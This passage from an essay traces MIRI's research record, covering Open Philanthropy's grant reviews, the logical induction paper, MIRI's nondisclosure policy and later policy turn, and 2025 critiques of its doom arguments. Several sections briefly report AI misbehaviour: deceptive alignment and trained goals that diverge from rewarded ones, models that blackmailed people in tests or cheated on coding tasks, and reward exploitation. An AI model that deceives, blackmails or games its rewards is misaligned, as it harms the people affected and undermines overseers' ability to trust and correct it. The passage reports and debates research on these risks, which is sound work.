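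MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If so, poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. Yet the outside reviewer of the theorem-proving paper had recognised it as good work just by reading it. That was only one reviewer, in a field with established standards, but it suggests that Soares underestimated what outsiders could judge without such discussions.

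Soares agreed that neither of the other two papers was compelling alone, but he had meant them to count as a single result. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that statements known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than one. The online-learning paper gives a way to respect observed patterns, such as how often each digit of pi turns up. This interested MIRI because the obvious method for achieving either seemed to rule out the other. Soares said both results were easy to prove once somebody had thought to look for them, and that the online-learning proof had taken less than a week.

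Soares thought a different paper, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", would have done better, and put its chance of a good outside review at more than 40%. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein wrote it for the 2016 UAI conference. The problem arises when several agents try to learn each other's behavior. Each must start by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others really use, but those strategies depend on what the others expect. MIRI had submitted the paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the other criteria. The review therefore probably made MIRI's recent work look somewhat weaker than it was.

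### The argument with Lewis

Gregory Lewis, the longstanding critic who had compared MIRI's output with that of Norwegian computer scientists, raised this with Soares in October 2016. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had chosen the papers. But he couldn't understand why MIRI had submitted technically unimpressive work when people already doubted the technical quality of its research. He would have sent the papers academics were likely to think best.

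Soares called it an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and Soares had said they were unlikely to impress the outside reviewers. He meant to warn that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant that outside reviewers would be poor judges of the papers, and then gave the advisers' reviews considerable weight.

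Lewis was more troubled by the idea that experts needed long talks with MIRI to see the value of its work. He struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on it. Lewis wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research.

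Soares took much of the blame. He had let the early discussions focus on which disaster each piece of research would prevent, although MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Midway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares found that many of the ideas had come across wrongly. Soares accepted that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer successes.

This explains some of the time wasted, but probably not the verdict. In 2017, after further discussions with MIRI, Dewey gave this line of research about a 10% chance of being significantly helpful in building safe AI. He thought the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, which he wouldn't have expected if they had simply failed to understand them. (He still wanted somebody to pursue the research, at about MIRI's existing scale, because few others would.)

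The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a better case for MIRI when he explained why he was donating to it. He called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", because the hard part of opening a new subject can be stating the problem precisely, after which the proofs may be easy. Steinhardt replied that several reviewers had considered whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems it wanted to solve, and hadn't been convinced. Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction, but he was still more willing than Open Philanthropy to assume that MIRI was doing valuable work and explaining it badly.

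### Logical induction

MIRI's best answer to these criticisms was the result it had kept confidential. Garrabrant and four colleagues released it in September 2016 as "Logical Induction", which treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market.

Every day the market sets a price for each mathematical statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A computer slowly proves statements one after another, which settles the bets on them. The traders are all the strategies a computer could carry out reasonably quickly. The market counts as a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

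Suppose that each day brings a new statement of the form "this digit of pi is 7", about a digit so remote that the answer comes much later. The market prices every such statement at 50 cents, and a trader sells one share at a time. If 7 turns up in a tenth of cases, as it seems to, the trader pays out $1 one time in ten and makes 40 cents a share on average. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, it can limit its possible losses while its profits grow forever. The rule forbids this, so the price can't stay at 50 cents. It can't stay at 4 cents either, because another trader would buy and make 6 cents a share on average. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless the digits have some pattern that a fast program could find.

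The same rule makes the prices consistent with each other. Exactly one of the ten statements "this digit is 0", "this digit is 1" and so on is true. If their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share in each, pay out $1 and keep 20 cents whatever the digit is. Over time, the total must therefore approach $1, even for digits that nobody has worked out.

The online-learning paper had tried to capture patterns like the one in the digits, and "Inductive Coherence" had tried to capture relationships like the sum of $1. Logical induction gets both from one rule. This supports Soares's claim that the two weak papers were steps towards something better, although the reviewers couldn't have known that from the material they had.

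Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such a market is possible, by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm pools a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If the pool is buying a share, the algorithm can raise the share's price until the buying stops.

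The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, and its prices might be unreasonable for a very long time before then. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" had made the same objection to that paper.

MIRI pointed donors to discussions of the result on two mathematics blogs, Shtetl-Optimized and the n-Category Café. Lewis objected that the bloggers were already close to MIRI. Soares said that one of them, Qiaochu Yuan, had once been an unpaid intern at MIRI, but that Scott Aaronson, who writes Shtetl-Optimized, had never worked with MIRI.

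A short version appeared in the proceedings of a 2017 conference on reasoning about knowledge. Bensinger said in 2016 that MIRI was submitting the full paper to journals, but none had published it by early 2018. The paper's uses since then have been theoretical. In 2023, for example, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on it in a theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions.

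### The grant of 2017

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety whom others in the field regarded as outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had never found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

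Outsiders can't check the review that led to the larger grant. When a critic asked to see the reasoning, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share it or to name the reviewer. It had published far more of the evidence for the much smaller 2016 grant.

During the argument in 2016, Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy wouldn't think better of MIRI's research in its next review, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis conceded the bet, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI.

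## What became of the research after 2017, and how is the charge made now?

About a year after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a particular expected benefit to safety.

Much of the private work belonged to a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Programmers normally train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Soares thought that a very capable AI built this way would be too opaque for anyone to be sure of its goals, so MIRI was looking for a different foundation that people could understand from the start. He warned that the new approach would not be able to do practical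 tasks, such as sorting cat pictures, any time soon.

One of Soares's reasons for secrecy was that good theory might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. He compared two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the answer more trustworthy but no quicker to reach, so publishing it could hardly do harm. Probability theory helped people develop image recognition, even though it can't recognise a cat by itself. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a new idea about AI would resemble.

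He also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be risky to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted that they benefited much from it. Similarly, most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity to a few equations.

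The example partly undercuts Soares's argument, because Faraday published his research through the Royal Society, and Maxwell learned from it there. Soares's more specific complaint about academic publishing was that he knew of no AI journal or conference that would take a paper whose main message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. He had solved the original version of one problem from the 2014 agenda, about agents that build successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

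Soares admitted that the policy would deprive MIRI of useful criticism from other scientists and make it harder for donors to judge the work. MIRI could accept this because it was no longer so short of money. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the private share of its research in 2018 was larger than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had expected.

### Paying for research that outsiders couldn't read

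A donor who writes as Larks compared the output of AI safety charities with their budgets every year. Larks's *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017, reports that when MIRI was asked for its main achievements that year, it pointed to many posts on its own research forum. Larks gave credit only for finished papers, and so thought 2017 looked worse than 2016. Larks cared less about peer review than about whether there was a paper at all, since outsiders could hardly evaluate anything else. Larks warned that MIRI might go on to do valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside".

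The new policy made this much worse, and Larks, who had given to MIRI for many years, stopped donating at the end of 2018. Donors couldn't tell a group that was withholding dangerous insights from one that had nothing to publish. Yet refusing to fund any secret research would tempt researchers to reveal risky ideas for money. Larks suggested that a few large donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

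MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy, which raised it to $2,652,500 that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, the largest grant MIRI had received. Together with what remained of the 2019 money, it covered about 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how it set these sums. A committee of staff and outside advisers read material from each organisation, discussed it and voted on how to divide a budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It had found each group's strengths and weaknesses particularly hard to understand. In 2016 it had published nine reviews of MIRI's papers, but its public explanations of the 2019 and 2020 grants are a few sentences each, refer to the earlier pros and cons, and don't mention anyone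 reading the private research. Some committee members may have read it, but smaller donors had no way to know, so the size of the 2020 grant is poor evidence that the research was good.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

Eight months after announcing that grant, MIRI stopped treating the programme as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep concentrating on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

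A MIRI employee later said much the same of a research push they dated to 2020 and 2021. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet" but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

Outsiders can't work out what the programme cost. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020. It spent at least $13 million in 2019 and 2020 together, and it called the programme its largest focus of those years. Ambitious research often fails, and failure alone doesn't make it a waste of money. Publishing a failure at least helps other researchers learn what not to try, but Soares's announcement gave only the programme's general aim and possible reasons for its failure, with no technical account of what his team had attempted.

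By 2024 MIRI had reached a similar verdict on the whole field. Its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI 2024) said that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed. That December MIRI (2024) said the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

MIRI was judging its research by whether it would prevent human extinction, a test that an excellent mathematics department would fail, so these statements don't settle whether the research was good by ordinary standards. A commenter on the strategy update thought it was too early to call the research a failure even by MIRI's test. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and pointed out that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

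### What still came out

MIRI continued to publish some work, though it warned in 2020 that this work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". The table lists the main items from 2017 on.

| Work | Subject | Form | Authors from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Functional Decision Theory" (2017) | How to choose when others can predict the choice | Preprint | No |
| "Embedded Agency" (2018) | Agents that are part of the world they reason about | Blog series, later a preprint | No |
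| "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) | Trained systems with goals of their own | Preprint | FHI and OpenAI |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" (2020) | Functional decision theory, for philosophers | Journal article | Ben Levinstein |
| "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" (2020) | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Journal article | No |
| "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" (2020) | Agents that manipulate what they learn about their goals | Proceedings paper | FHI and DeepMind |
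| "An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI" (2020) | Comparison of safety plans | Preprint | No |
| Cartesian frames (2020) | Where to draw the line between agent and world | Blog series | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | Reasoning when every available hypothesis may be false | Blog series | No |
| "Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets" (2021) | Working out from data what came first | Preprint | No |

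Only three of the ten went through peer review. MIRI contributed little to one of those, "Pitfalls". Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI and was a MIRI research associate, wrote it with three DeepMind researchers. Larks found little new in the two decision theory papers, which mostly explained older ideas better.

Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets is a good example of what MIRI could still do in public. Suppose somebody has records of two bits, one sent down a noisy telephone line and one received, but doesn't know which is which. The line garbles one bit in ten, and the sender transmits 1 more often than 0. The chance of an error doesn't depend on the bit sent, but it does depend on the bit received, because a received 0 is more likely to be a garbled 1 than a received 1 is to be a garbled 0. Garrabrant's method uses this difference to infer that the sent bit came first, which standard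 methods based on the correlation between the two bits can't do.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" has been much more widely used. Evan Hubinger wrote it with Garrabrant and three others, and MIRI had first announced it as "The Inner Alignment Problem". It describes the risk that training may produce a system with a goal different from the one its trainers rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but people have other goals and use birth control. AI safety researchers now routinely use the paper's terms "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment". It never appeared in a journal, so a count of reviewed papers would miss the most influential work that MIRI helped to produce in these years. But MIRI can claim only part of the credit, and the paper is about the kind of trained system that MIRI had hoped to replace through its private programme.

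### Public argument and policy

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI was doing research and leaving outreach to others. By January 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication first. It had less hope of a technical solution, and after the release of ChatGPT it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

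Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and that technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, would do more to persuade government scientists and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Meanwhile MIRI's technical governance team was studying how governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. In 2025 the team published a research agenda, several papers and a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI.

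At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. In the appeal, MIRI claimed that it had focused on technical research since 2000, but in its 2024 strategy update it had said that it was mostly building communities from about 2006 to 2012.

One reader of the appeal asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the last several years. A MIRI employee replied that donors who wanted to buy a known product should send MIRI less money, because it had never been "quite so clear and concrete and locked-in". The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things, most of which would fail. The reader pointed out that other charities also change direction but still explain what worked, and asked which projects had been "home runs". The employee named the agent foundations research and the book.

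Counting papers is a poor way to judge MIRI, because the total will matter little whether or not it persuades governments to agree to a halt. Karnofsky's 2012 request for goals that outsiders could measure suits it better. MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book influenced their thinking, but donors can't easily check that, and the influence may lead to nothing. Expert review still matters for the governance team, because MIRI could be wrong on technical questions such as whether an inspector could detect a hidden data centre.

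Peer review is also a weaker measure of any research group's work than it was in 2012. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish many of their safety results on their own websites, much as MIRI did with its technical reports. AI has made papers much easier to write, so the number a group produces is weaker evidence of how much it has discovered.

### The demand for testable claims

Critics in 2025 mostly asked for evidence rather than papers. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, called the method of Yudkowsky and Soares "more theology than science". The founders had a commercial interest in the matter, since their critics said that Mechanize's work would destroy the world, but that interest doesn't determine whether their objections are correct.

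Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with desires nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answered that evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. They thought training was more like bringing up a child, who will very probably come to think it wrong to lend money at interest if everyone around them thinks so.

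Barnett and colleagues also complained that no observation seemed to count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cited AI models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on programming tasks as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that people blackmail and cheat too. Yudkowsky and Soares said good behaviour proved little, because companies had trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues wrote that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings in home-made biscuits might be planning to poison the office.

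One reader replied that the worst behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence now shouldn't reassure anyone. The reader added that a logical argument can be sound before there is any data. This is a fair answer to the claim that only experiments count, but it also means that the theory's most important prediction can't be tested until it may be too late, which was Barnett and colleagues' complaint. Another reader thought the argument about alien motives was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous enough.

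Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, said that current systems were bearing out MIRI's warnings about deception and hacking. Barnett and colleagues accepted that models exploit flaws in their training rewards and considered this a plausible risk, but they disputed that it would lead to the death of everyone on Earth. They expected engineers to find and correct such faults over successive versions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would leave no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

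### Deep learning

Another complaint was that MIRI had never revised its ideas to account for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind nearly all current AI. Yarrow Bouchard made this complaint in the fundraiser discussion, drawing on Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk Magazine*. Bouchard said that Yudkowsky still thought around 2015 that symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, was the more likely route to human-level intelligence, and that he had never explained why he changed his mind. Bouchard also said that Yudkowsky had no training or research experience in deep learning, although MIRI paid him about $600,000 a year.

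Sabien answered that the choice of technology had never been essential to the argument. A chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but can predict that Stockfish will win. In his view, deep learning made matters worse, because engineers don't understand the systems it produces. He said that experts were divided on Yudkowsky's competence and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took Yudkowsky seriously. Bouchard replied that Hinton shared the general worry about AI but hadn't vouched for Yudkowsky's technical knowledge.

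The evidence about Yudkowsky's earlier views is weak. Bouchard recalled a Facebook discussion without quoting it, and another participant cited a 2008 essay to dispute the claim. MIRI's plans are better evidence. In 2018 Soares considered it possible that deep learning was already close to human-level AI, and he wanted an alternative to gradient descent because he thought human-level AI built that way would be unsafe. So MIRI had taken deep learning into account by then, but it had chosen to work on a replacement, which it never produced.

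Open Philanthropy's experts warned in 2016 that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They haven't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but with ten years left, the experts' condition looks likely to be met.

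MIRI now largely agrees with those experts that its research won't be ready in time, but disagrees about what to do about it. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" had wanted work closer to real systems, but in 2020 MIRI's research leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups were pursuing.
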